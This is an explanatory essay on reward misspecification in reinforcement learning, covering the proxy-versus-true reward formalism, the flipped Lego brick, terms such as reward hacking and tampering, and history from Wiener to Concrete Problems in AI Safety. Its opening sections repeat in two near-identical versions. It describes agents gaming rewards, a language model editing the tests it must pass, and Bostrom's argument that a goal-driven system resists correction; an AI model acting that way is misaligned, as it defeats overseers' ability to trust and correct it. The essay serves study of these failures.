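# Reward misspecification: how agents optimise the reward they are given instead of the outcome intended

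## What a reward asks of an agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a number called the reward. Programs trained this way have beaten top professionals at Go and several video games, and the companies that build language models use the method to improve the models' mathematics and programming. A well-known weakness of the method is that somebody has to write the reward down, or build something that computes it, and the result may differ from what that person wanted. This difference is called reward misspecification. A program trained on a misspecified reward may find behaviour that earns a lot of reward but that its designer would never have asked for.

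For a long time researchers shared such cases as amusing stories. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from across machine learning, 16 of them newly documented by the scientists involved. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the problem is older than the deep neural networks in most of those accounts, and the basic mathematics is the same without such networks.

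### The loop and the return

The learner, called the agent, takes turns with its environment, which is everything it acts upon. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. Every 50 milliseconds, the agent observed the angles and speeds of the arm's joints and fingers and the positions of the two bricks. It responded with an action, a set of nine numbers that controlled the speeds of six joints and three fingers. The simulator then advanced by one step and returned a new observation and a reward. Each attempt at the task, called an episode, lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds.

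The state describes the situation fully enough that knowing the past would not improve a prediction of what comes next. The policy, usually written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, usually with later rewards reduced by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

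Chance enters through the policy and through the environment, and one policy can therefore earn different returns on different runs. Training tries to raise the average, the expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Anyone who writes a reward function thereby ranks every possible policy by its expected return, including policies that the writer has never imagined.

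Training turns the reward into behaviour in two steps. The agent first tries actions sampled from its current policy. The training algorithm then makes actions followed by a higher return more probable and actions followed by a lower return less probable. OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient*, a tutorial on a basic algorithm of this kind, presents that adjustment as the key idea of policy gradient methods. Other algorithms, including the one that trained the Lego arm, learn to estimate the return that each action leads to and shift the policy towards actions with high estimates, so the reward still determines which actions the policy comes to favour.

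Neither step refers to what the designer meant. The designer's intention affects training only through the reward they write. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore says that engineers must log measures of the real task separately from the training reward, since the reward can rise while the agent performs the real task badly.

A reward is also a thin sort of instruction. It grades what the agent did and never shows what the agent should have done, so the agent has to search for good behaviour, and nothing keeps the search near the solution that the designer had in mind. (Whether an agent trained like this ends up aiming at reward, or merely keeps habits that reward once strengthened, is a separate question on which researchers disagree.)

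### Reward times visits

There is a second way to write the expected return, and it makes the problem much easier to see. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, build their theory on it. Instead of adding up rewards moment by moment, count how often the policy takes each action in each state. For a state $s$ and an action $a$, the visit count is the expected number of times that the policy takes $a$ in $s$, with later visits discounted just as later rewards are:

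$$F^{\pi}(s,a) = p_0 + \gamma p_1 + \gamma^2 p_2 + \cdots$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the agent is in state $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$ there. Each visit earns the reward $R(s,a)$, averaged over whatever may happen next. Grouping the terms of the return by state and action instead of by time gives

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Expected return is the reward for each state-action pair multiplied by how often the policy visits that pair, summed over all pairs. Similarly, a shopkeeper can total the day's sales by adding them one by one or by multiplying each item's price by the number sold and adding the results, and both methods give the same total.

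For the Lego arm, one of the reward functions that Popov and colleagues tried gave 0.125 for each step with the fingers around the first brick, 0.25 for each step with that brick in the air, and 1 for each step with the bricks stacked. Without discounting, a policy that spends 10 steps approaching the brick, 20 with the fingers around it, 20 holding it up and the last 100 with the bricks stacked has a return of 20 × 0.125 + 20 × 0.25 + 100 × 1 = 107.5. A policy that lifts the brick just as fast and then holds it up until time runs out has a return of 20 × 0.125 + 120 × 0.25 = 32.5. The reward function ranks the two policies correctly, but this helps only if learning finds the better one, and Popov and colleagues found that with this reward function alone, learning stopped at grasping.

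In this formula, the designer sets $R$, while the policy and the environment together determine $F^{\pi}$. The visit counts add up to a fixed total, which is the length of the episode, or $1/(1-\gamma)$ when the loop runs forever with discounting. An agent that spends more time in one situation therefore spends less in the others.

### An error and a search

The true reward is the reward that would rank behaviours as the designer would. In practice hardly anyone can write it down, and training runs on a proxy reward that stands in for it. With both on the same scale, the formula gives the gap between what a policy appears to achieve and what it does achieve:

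$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - J_{\text{true}}(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \big(R_{\text{proxy}}(s,a) - R_{\text{true}}(s,a)\big)\, F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The first factor in each term is the error in the reward, which exists before training begins. The second is how often the agent visits the situation, which training changes. An error adds nothing to the gap if the agent never reaches the situation where it occurs, but it counts again at every visit if the agent settles there. Training on the proxy shifts visits towards situations with high proxy reward, including those where that reward is too high.

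Popov and colleagues trained a robot arm to stack Lego bricks. When they rewarded only a finished stack, the agent never learned the task, because random movement almost never produces a stack. They therefore added smaller rewards for progress, known as shaping rewards, including one for grasping the brick. In one version, the reward function used the wrong reference point to locate the brick, and the agent learned to flip the brick over. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind article that retells the case, identify this point as the brick's bottom face, whose height determined the reward. While the brick is upright, a high bottom face means that it has been lifted. But turning the brick upside down on the table also raises that face, and is much easier than placing it on another brick.

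This error affected the arm's behaviour only because the arm was skilled enough to turn a brick over. With the right reference point, the same arm would have earned no reward for flipping it.

Popov and colleagues found two other faults while designing the reward. One agent learned a grasp that earned the grasping reward but was useless for stacking. Another held on to its brick, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Anyone watching the arm could see that something was wrong, and the researchers could revise the reward and train again. A policy from the finished project stacked the bricks in 95.5 per cent of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. Still, a reward without such gaps needs a longer description than one would guess, and a designer can easily forget one of the conditions. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a fuller description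 of "stacked" would also require the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick.

Not every wrong reward does harm. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine deliberately wrong proxies for simulated tasks such as traffic control and insulin dosing, then checked the resulting policies against a true reward they had written for each task. Five of the proxies led to policies that did badly by the true reward, and four did not. Pan and colleagues call the second ingredient optimisation power, though the more usual name is optimisation pressure. They define it as the range of policies the agent can effectively search, which depends on factors such as model size and length of training. An experimenter can vary it without changing the reward, so the two ingredients can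 be separated in experiments as well as in theory.

Krakovna and colleagues describe two ways to judge an agent that flips the brick. For a researcher developing learning algorithms, the stated objective is the task. Such researchers use Atari games to test whether an algorithm can find a way to a high score, and finding one through a loophole counts in the algorithm's favour. For someone who needs bricks stacked, the same behaviour is a failure caused by the reward, not the learning algorithm. Improving the algorithm will not help this person and may make the outcome worse, because a weak algorithm that misses the loophole can end up closer to the intended result than a strong one that finds it.

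The same search that finds loopholes can also find useful new strategies. In its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a stone on the fifth line of the board, where convention allowed only the third or fourth. In an interview reprinted by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver, one of AlphaGo's creators, recalls that some players suspected the operator had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, and people called it creative because winning was what the designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues place the move on the same spectrum as the flipped brick and concede that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of surprise apart. I think this is because the difference depends on what the designer wanted, which is not part of the training loop.

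## What a reward asks of an agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a number called the reward. Programs trained this way have beaten top professionals at Go and several video games, and the companies that build language models use the method to improve them at mathematics and programming. Somebody has to write the reward down, or build something that computes it, and the result may differ from what that person wanted. This difference is called reward misspecification, and it is a well-known weakness of the method. A program trained on a misspecified reward may find behaviour that collects a lot of reward but that its designer would never have asked for.

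Researchers long shared such cases as amusing stories. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from across machine learning, 16 of them newly documented by the scientists involved. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the problem is older than the deep neural networks in most of those accounts, and the basic mathematics is the same without such networks.

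### The loop and the return

The learner is the agent, everything it acts upon is the environment, and the two take turns. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained an agent to control a simulated robot arm, pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. Every 50 milliseconds the agent observed the angles and speeds of the arm's joints and fingers and the positions of the two bricks. It responded with an action, which was a set of nine numbers that set the speeds of six joints and three fingers. The simulator then advanced one step and returned a new observation and a reward. One attempt at the task, or episode, lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds.

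The state describes the agent's situation fully enough that knowing the past would not improve a prediction of what comes next. The policy, $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, usually with later rewards weighted less by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its original value.

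Chance enters through the policy and through the environment, and one policy can therefore earn different returns on different runs. Training tries to raise the average, the expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Anyone who writes a reward function thereby ranks every possible policy by its expected return, including policies that the writer has never imagined.

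Training turns the reward into behaviour in two steps. The agent first samples actions from its current policy. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy so that actions followed by a higher return become more probable and those followed by a lower return become less probable. OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient*, a tutorial on a basic algorithm of this kind, presents this adjustment as the key idea behind policy gradient methods. Other algorithms, including the one that trained the Lego arm, learn to estimate the return each action leads to and shift the policy towards actions with high estimates. In both cases, the reward determines which actions the policy comes to favour.

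Neither step refers to what the designer intended, which affects the agent only through the reward the designer writes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* concludes from this that engineers must log measures of the real task separately from the training reward, because the reward can rise while the agent does badly at the task.

A reward is also a thin sort of instruction. It grades what the agent did and never shows what the agent should have done, so the agent has to search for good behaviour, and nothing keeps the search near the solution that the designer had in mind. (Whether an agent trained like this ends up aiming at reward, or merely keeps habits that reward once strengthened, is a separate question on which researchers disagree.)

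### Reward times visits

There is a second way to write the expected return, and it makes the problem much easier to see. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, build their theory on it. Instead of adding up rewards moment by moment, count how often the policy takes each action in each state. For a state $s$ and an action $a$, the visit count is the expected number of times that the policy takes $a$ in $s$, with the same discount on later visits as on later rewards:

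$$F^{\pi}(s,a) = p_0 + \gamma p_1 + \gamma^2 p_2 + \cdots$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the agent is in state $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$ there. Each visit earns the reward $R(s,a)$, averaged over whatever may happen next. Grouping the terms of the return by state and action instead of by time gives

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

A policy's expected return is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the reward for each pair times how often the policy visits it. Similarly, a shopkeeper can calculate the day's takings by adding up every sale, or by multiplying each item's price by the number sold and adding up the results.

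One of the reward functions that Popov and colleagues tried for the Lego arm gave 0.125 for each step with the fingers at the first brick, 0.25 for each step with that brick in the air, and 1 for each step with the bricks stacked. Without discounting, a policy that spends 10 steps approaching the brick, 20 at the brick, 20 holding it up and the last 100 with the stack complete has a return of 20 × 0.125 + 20 × 0.25 + 100 × 1 = 107.5. A policy that lifts the brick just as fast and then holds it up until time runs out has a return of 20 × 0.125 + 120 × 0.25 = 32.5. The reward function ranks these two policies correctly, but a correct ranking helps only if the search finds the top-ranked policy. When the agent started every episode with both bricks on the table, it learned to grasp the brick but got no further.

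The formula also separates $R$, which the designer sets, from $F^{\pi}$, which the policy and the environment together determine. The visit counts always add up to the length of the episode, or to $1/(1-\gamma)$ when the loop runs forever with discounting, so an agent that spends more time in one situation spends less in the others.

### An error and a search

The true reward is the reward that would rank behaviours as the designer would. In practice hardly anyone can write it down, and training runs on a proxy reward that stands in for it. With both on the same scale, the formula gives the gap between what a policy appears to achieve and what it does achieve:

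$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - J_{\text{true}}(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \big(R_{\text{proxy}}(s,a) - R_{\text{true}}(s,a)\big)\, F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The difference in brackets is the error in the reward, which exists before training begins. Training changes the visit count. An error counts towards the gap every time the agent visits the situation where it occurs, so an error in a situation the agent never reaches adds nothing. Training on the proxy shifts visits towards situations with high proxy reward, including those where the proxy reward is too high.

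When Popov and colleagues rewarded a robot arm only for finishing a stack of Lego bricks, the agent never learned the task, because random movement almost never produces a stack. They therefore added smaller rewards for progress (shaping rewards), including one for grasping. In one version, the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on the brick, and the agent learned to flip the brick over. According to *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind article that retells the case, this point was on the brick's bottom face, and the agent received reward for the height of that face. Lifting an upright brick raises its bottom face, but so does turning the brick upside down on the table, which is much easier than placing it on another brick.

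This failure happened only because the reward used the wrong reference point and the arm was skilled enough to turn a brick.

Popov and colleagues found two other faults while designing the reward. One agent learned a grasp that was unsuitable for stacking. Another held on to its brick, because stacking would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Both faults were visible to anyone watching the arm, and the researchers could revise the reward and train again. Their trained policies eventually stacked the bricks in 95.5 per cent of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. Still, a reward that leaves no such gap needs more conditions than one would guess, and a designer can easily forget one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a fuller description of "stacked" would also require the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line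 up with the top of the blue brick.

Not every wrong reward does harm. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine deliberately wrong proxies for simulated tasks such as traffic control and insulin dosing, trained agents on each, and checked the results against a true reward they had written for every task. Five of the proxies led to policies that did badly by the true reward, and four did not. Pan and colleagues use the term optimisation power for the range of policies an agent can effectively search, which depends on factors such as model size and training length. A closely related term, optimisation pressure, means how hard and how widely a search process looks for behaviour with a high proxy reward. An experimenter can raise this pressure without changing the reward, to see what the same error does under a stronger search.

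Whether exploiting a loophole counts as a failure depends on who is judging. Krakovna and colleagues describe two perspectives. Researchers developing learning algorithms treat the stated objective as the task. They use Atari games to test whether an algorithm can find a way to a high score, so an agent that does this through a loophole passes the test. For someone who needs bricks stacked, the same behaviour is a failure, caused by the reward rather than the learning algorithm. Improving the algorithm may even make the result worse for this person, because a stronger algorithm can find a loophole that a weaker one would miss.

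Searching for reward can lead an agent to useful discoveries as well as loopholes. In its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a stone on the fifth line of the board, where convention allowed only the third or fourth. In an interview reprinted by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver, one of AlphaGo's creators, recalls that some players suspected the operator had made a mistake. People called the move creative because it helped win the game, which was what AlphaGo's designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues place the move on a single spectrum with the flipped brick, and concede that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of surprise apart. The training loop can't provide one, because the difference depends on what the designer wanted, and the loop doesn't contain that information.

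### Four terms for the failure

Four terms recur in the literature, and the Lego arm can illustrate them all.

- Reward misspecification is a difference between the proxy reward and the true reward. It is a property of the reward, so a reward for the height of the bottom face is misspecified even if no robot ever flips a brick.
- Reward hacking is behaviour that gains proxy reward while doing badly by the true reward. Flipping the brick is reward hacking.
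- Specification gaming is satisfying the letter of any stated objective without the intended outcome. It covers the flipped brick, but also evolutionary algorithms and other searches that involve no reinforcement learning. Krakovna and colleagues add the student who copies another's homework to get the right answers.
- Reward tampering is reward hacking in which the agent changes the process that computes or delivers its reward. The arm would be tampering if it altered the program that calculates the brick's height.

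Authors define these terms differently. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) gives specification gaming as another name for reward hacking, but also lists it as one of six kinds of reward hacking, alongside tampering. Krakovna and colleagues use specification gaming as the broadest term. They count the training environment as part of the specification, along with the reward, so the term also covers an agent that exploits a bug in a simulator. Dharna and colleagues separate agents that break the intended limits of their environment from agents that exploit the reward signal, but acknowledge that their groups overlap.

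The boundary between tampering and ordinary gaming is also imprecise. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent in the real world may be able to affect the computer that stores its reward function or the people whose preferences it is supposed to serve. The usual assumption that the reward is computed in the environment, out of the agent's reach, is safe for an arm in a sealed simulation. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. A robot would tamper with the function by rewriting the height calculation, and with the inputs by holding a photograph of a finished stack in front of the camera. Skalse and colleagues treat all tampering as a special case of reward hacking and call its separation from ordinary gaming somewhat imprecise, because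 a reward function could in principle penalise tampering whenever the effects show up in the state.

The term "reward hacking" has since come to cover even more in work on language models. The forum post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes two phenomena that share the name. In one, training strengthens undesired behaviour because the reward function scores it highly. In the other, a model cheats on a task it was instructed to do. For example, a model may write long answers because its training reward favoured length, without necessarily cheating on anything a user asked for. A model that edits the tests it was told to pass is cheating, whether or not training rewarded it for doing so. The two often occur together, but the post argues that they need different remedies, and correcting the training reward can fix only behaviour that the reward produced.

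## Warnings about literal-minded machines, 1960 to 2016

People worried about machines that follow instructions too literally long before any machine could do much harm that way. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, traces the wider fear of advanced machines to fiction by Samuel Butler (1863) and Karel Čapek (1920). It credits the mathematician Norbert Wiener with locating the risk in the purpose people give a machine. Wiener taught at MIT and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

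### Wiener's article of 1960

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, disputed the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers did not put in. His main evidence was checkers programs that learn. The simplest game-playing programs give fixed weights to features such as pieces won or lost, mobility and command of the board, and choose the move with the highest total. A learning program also stops from time to time to work out, from the record of past games, which weights would have corresponded best to winning. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, such programs were markedly better at checkers than their programmers.

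The weighted total is a proxy for winning, and Wiener noticed that the programs using it were clumsy at finishing a game. Most of them played by the same strategy throughout, although the value of pieces matters less once the board is nearly empty and the main task is to manoeuvre into position. This fault is fairly easy to repair in checkers because the rules define exactly who has won, and the program can keep testing its weights against that result. Wiener proposed a second round of learning for positions in which the opponent has few pieces left.

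Wiener thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day decide when to push the button in a "push-button war". Humanity would probably not survive enough real wars for the machines to learn from, so they would have to learn from a war game. If the game's rules for victory differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might find a policy that won "on points" and sacrificed everything the country cared about, including its survival. The designer has to use a proxy because real war is too terrible to practise on, and for the same reason nobody would discover the error until the machine fought one.

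Wiener's other examples are more domestic. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The sorcerer's apprentice makes a broom carry water, cannot make it stop, and nearly drowns. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes on a talisman for £200 without specifying how he should receive it. Soon afterwards, an official from the factory where his son works tells him that the machinery has killed the son, and that the company is sending £200 as consolation.

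The core of Wiener's article is his argument that the owner's ability to switch the factory off is not enough. He granted that people can probably come to understand any machine they build eventually, but they may do so only after it has finished its task, when their criticism comes too late to matter. To intervene in time, the operator also needs information that shows when to do so. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work well but who cannot stand up because he cannot feel the position of his limbs.

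He concluded that if people use a machine that acts too fast and too irrevocably for them to interfere, they had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". The simulated Lego arm doesn't meet this condition, because its failures did no damage and the researchers could correct the reward between runs. The bottle factory does, because its owner gets the sales figures late. Even a slow machine can meet the condition if its owner learns about a problem only after the damage is done.

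A few years later, Wiener gave a definition of learning in *God and Golem, Inc.* that has the same difficulty. A system learns if it adjusts how it turns inputs into outputs so that its performance tends to improve by some criterion of merit. By this definition, a machine that gets steadily better at a foolish task counts as learning. Wiener also described natural selection as a kind of learning by the race rather than the individual.

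### Samuel's refutation

Wiener's best example was the best-known learning checkers program, written by Arthur Samuel of IBM. Samuel replied to Wiener in *Science* in September 1960 with an article that he called a refutation. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reprints the core of it. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from the occasional malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions a machine seems to have are "the intentions of the human programmer, as specified in advance", or subsidiary intentions that follow from these by the programmer's own rules. He argued that anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

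This answers part of Wiener's article, which had revived Butler's prediction that machines would come to dominate humanity and compared an intelligent machine to a clever Greek slave who ends up running his Roman master's affairs. A checkers program has no wish to run anyone's affairs. Samuel could also explain why the program beat him without crediting it with originality. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a *Fortune* article, gives Samuel's account. The program looked ahead through moves and replies, remembered past positions and how they had turned out, and improved how it appraised new ones. It won because its memory, accuracy and speed let it carry out in seconds an analysis that would take a person years.

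However, that last point supports Wiener's premise about time. If a person would need years to repeat the analysis, no one can check it before the next move.

The phrase "as specified in advance" also doesn't resolve the problem of the bottle factory. The owner specified maximum production and got it, so the machine's output followed from its instructions, which included the owner's mistake. Samuel's subsidiary intentions make the problem a little worse, since a programmer who writes down a goal is also committed to whatever means follow from it, and can't list all of those beforehand. Samuel therefore refuted the claim that machines might develop purposes of their own, but he did not address the claim that people might give them the wrong ones, which is the claim that reward misspecification depends on.

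Samuel never changed his mind. The abstract of Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, opens by calling the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and Wiener's later interest in the dangers of automation almost paranoid. Samuel preferred a 1952 paper in which Wiener had said that machines threatened humanity only as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". But a badly chosen goal is such an embodiment. Wiener's worry also predated 1960. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, he wrote in an unpublished 1949 essay for *The New York Times* that machines would do what people asked and "not what we ought to ask them to do".

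Some writers of the period made the point without genies. Burck reports a warning by David Johnson and Arthur Kobler that a computer might plot the route of a new highway from physical factors alone and overlook the ugliness the road would create. They feared that people would accept such answers because they looked neat and decisive. Wiener expressed a similar fear in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, and attributed the danger to "intellectual laziness". The psychologist Ulric Neisser, whom Burck also quotes, observed that human activity serves many motives at once, while a program attends only to the problem assigned to it. Neisser thought this harmless in technical work, where success is simple to define, but extremely important in military, economic or moral decisions.

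Burck complained that Johnson and Kobler argued from supposition and extrapolation instead of experience, and added that a company which handed its judgement over to a computer would soon lose to smarter competitors. His complaint about the evidence was fair in 1964, because no computer of the time had enough freedom of action to provide that experience.

### Professors, bankers and test scores

People in organisations had long worked to targets that others set. In the mid-1970s three scholars, each in a different field, described the effects of such targets, though none had machines in mind.

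*On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975), by the management scholar Steven Kerr, collects cases in which an organisation rewards one kind of behaviour while hoping for another. Universities hope for good teaching but reward research and publications, so a professor who neglects teaching is responding sensibly. An insurance company wanted its staff to settle surgical claims accurately, and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. This measure tended to miss overpayments, because customers who receive too much usually keep quiet. The company also tracked the share of claims that staff paid within two days, which discouraged them from taking the time to write to doctors about doubtful claims. New employees soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" Kerr partly blamed managers' fascination with objective criteria and their habit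 of rewarding whatever behaviour is easiest to see.

Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England, and his subject was monetary policy. In the 1960s British data had shown a fairly stable relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and the rate of interest. In 1971 the Bank lifted its ceilings on bank lending and planned to control the growth of money through interest rates, which meant relying on that relationship. Banks began to compete for deposits in new ways, and the money supply grew much faster than the old equations predicted. Goodhart drew the general lesson in 1975: an observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. (The more familiar wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997. Formal versions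 of the law came later still.)

Donald Campbell, a psychologist who worked on the evaluation of social programmes, had been making a similar claim since about 1969. In his best-known version, from 1976, he argued that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more people will corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will distort the process it is meant to monitor. Campbell thought achievement tests could measure general achievement quite well when teachers aimed at general competence, but lost this value once the scores became the goal. He described a scheme in Texarkana that paid private contractors according to their pupils' test gains. The contractors taught the pupils the answers to questions on the final test.

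These describe two different faults, though people often quote them as one finding. The universities' reward left out teaching from the start, and anyone who compared it with the university's stated aims could have seen this before any professor responded. The Bank's equations and the achievement tests stopped being informative because people acted on them. This second fault is harder for the designer of a proxy reward to catch. Checking the proxy against old data will not reveal it, since nobody was optimising the proxy when the data were collected.

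It is less obvious how much of this applies to machines. Kerr's professors wanted promotion, and the Texarkana contractors presumably knew that memorised answers were not an education, but a checkers program has no such motives or knowledge. Goodhart's version, however, doesn't require cheating or bad faith, only that the process being controlled responds to the control. Reinforcement learning meets that requirement by design, because training changes what the agent does according to the reward it receives.

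### Paperclips and omitted variables

The example that became famous was imaginary, but by the end of the century a few real programs had failed in similar, small ways. In the early 1980s, a rule in a program called Eurisko gained credit for discoveries that other rules had made. In 1998, a program controlling a simulated bicycle learned to ride in circles.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, discusses superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He first uses paperclips to argue that an artificial mind need not have humanlike motives. Its only goal could be to manufacture as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later he supposes that a well-meaning team makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, so that the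 machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. He does not say what the mistake was, so the example illustrates how much a wrong goal could matter in a very powerful system, but a designer can learn little from it about how goals go wrong. In the same paragraph, he raises a less famous possibility that is closer to the everyday problem. The machine might bring about a state of affairs that people would now call desirable, and they would find only afterwards that it had destroyed something essential to human life.

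Bostrom adds that correction might fail because the machine tries to prevent it, whereas Wiener's concern was that the operator would be too slow. An agent with a definite top goal will generally expect to achieve less of that goal if somebody replaces the goal with another. Samuel's objection does not apply here, because the resistance follows from the goal the programmers supplied and requires no independent will. However, the argument assumes a system with a clearly identified top goal, and Bostrom accepts that human beings may not have one.

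In 2003 Bostrom suggested that people could enlist a superintelligence to help work out what they really intended by a request. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) explains why understanding an intention would not be enough to make a machine act on it. The book introduces the term "perverse instantiation" for satisfying the criteria of a goal in a way that violates the intentions of the programmers who defined it. Given the goal of making people smile, a superintelligence might paralyse their facial muscles into permanent grins. If the programmers forbid interference with the face, it might stimulate the part of the brain that controls those muscles. The machine may know that nobody wanted this, but its goal is to produce smiles, and the programmers' intentions affect its choices only if the goal refers to them.

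*Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) describes the problem without the strange goal or spectacular machine that these stories all depend on. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, considered a system that optimises a function of $n$ variables when the objective depends on only $k$ of them, with $k < n$. Such a system will often set the remaining variables to extreme values, and if people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable.

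Wiener's factory can show why. Suppose that its staff have 10 hours a day to divide between making bottles and selling them, and that an hour's work either makes 100 bottles or sells 100. Let $m$ be the hours spent on making and $s$ the hours spent on selling. The objective counts bottles made:

$$\text{maximise } 100m \quad \text{subject to } m + s = 10,\; m \ge 0,\; s \ge 0$$

The best solution is $m = 10$ and $s = 0$, at which the factory makes 1,000 bottles a day and sells none. The objective neither rewards nor penalises selling, but selling falls to zero because it uses hours that could go into making bottles. An even split would sell 500 bottles. An optimiser that stopped at $m = 6$ would make 600 and sell 400, so the factory does better if it pursues the same wrong objective less thoroughly.

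The example also shows why Russell wrote "often" and not "always". If the objective had left out the colour of the bottles and every colour had cost the same, optimisation would not have favoured any colour. An omitted variable goes to an extreme when it competes with something that the objective counts. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests that the claim is likely to hold when a system drives some quantity to an unusually high or low value, but is less obviously true when the objective only requires values that might plausibly have occurred anyway. The post does not conclude that modest targets are safe. A factory that must produce exactly 600 bottles every day, with as little variation as possible, can still devote unlimited effort to preventing interruptions.

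### A research problem and a list of examples

In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper is about accidents, meaning harm that nobody intended and that comes from the poor design of an AI system, and it tries to describe them in terms that a machine-learning researcher could work on. It makes no assumption of superintelligence. Its running example is an office cleaning robot, and reward hacking is one of its five problems. (Russell's omitted variables come under another of the five, negative side effects, where the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.) The paper proposes six sources of reward hacking:

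- Partially observed goals. An agent can check the state of the world only through imperfect sensors. If the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, it can simply close its eyes.
- Complicated systems. Bugs become more likely as a program grows, and a usable hack becomes more likely as the agent and its range of strategies grow.
- Abstract rewards. A reward may have to refer to a concept that only a learned model can recognise, and unusual inputs can fool learned models.
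- Goodhart's law. A robot that cleans well may use a lot of bleach, but if its reward depends on bleach consumption it can pour the bleach down the drain.
- Feedback loops. A system that shows popular advertisements in larger type makes them more popular still, until a brief burst of interest turns into permanent dominance.
- Environmental embedding. Some physical device has to compute the reward, and an agent that can reach the device may be able to alter it.

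Some of these sources overlap. The robot with its eyes shut and the robot with the bleach both exploit a measurement that used to correlate with cleanliness. Still, the list was an advance on the fables, because each source gives designers something different to test or repair. The paper also proposed experiments, including more realistic versions of a "delusion box", an environment in which an agent can distort its own perception so that it appears to be doing well. Wiener had advised making quite sure of the purpose before starting the machine, while Amodei and colleagues looked for methods that would help when the designer was not sure.

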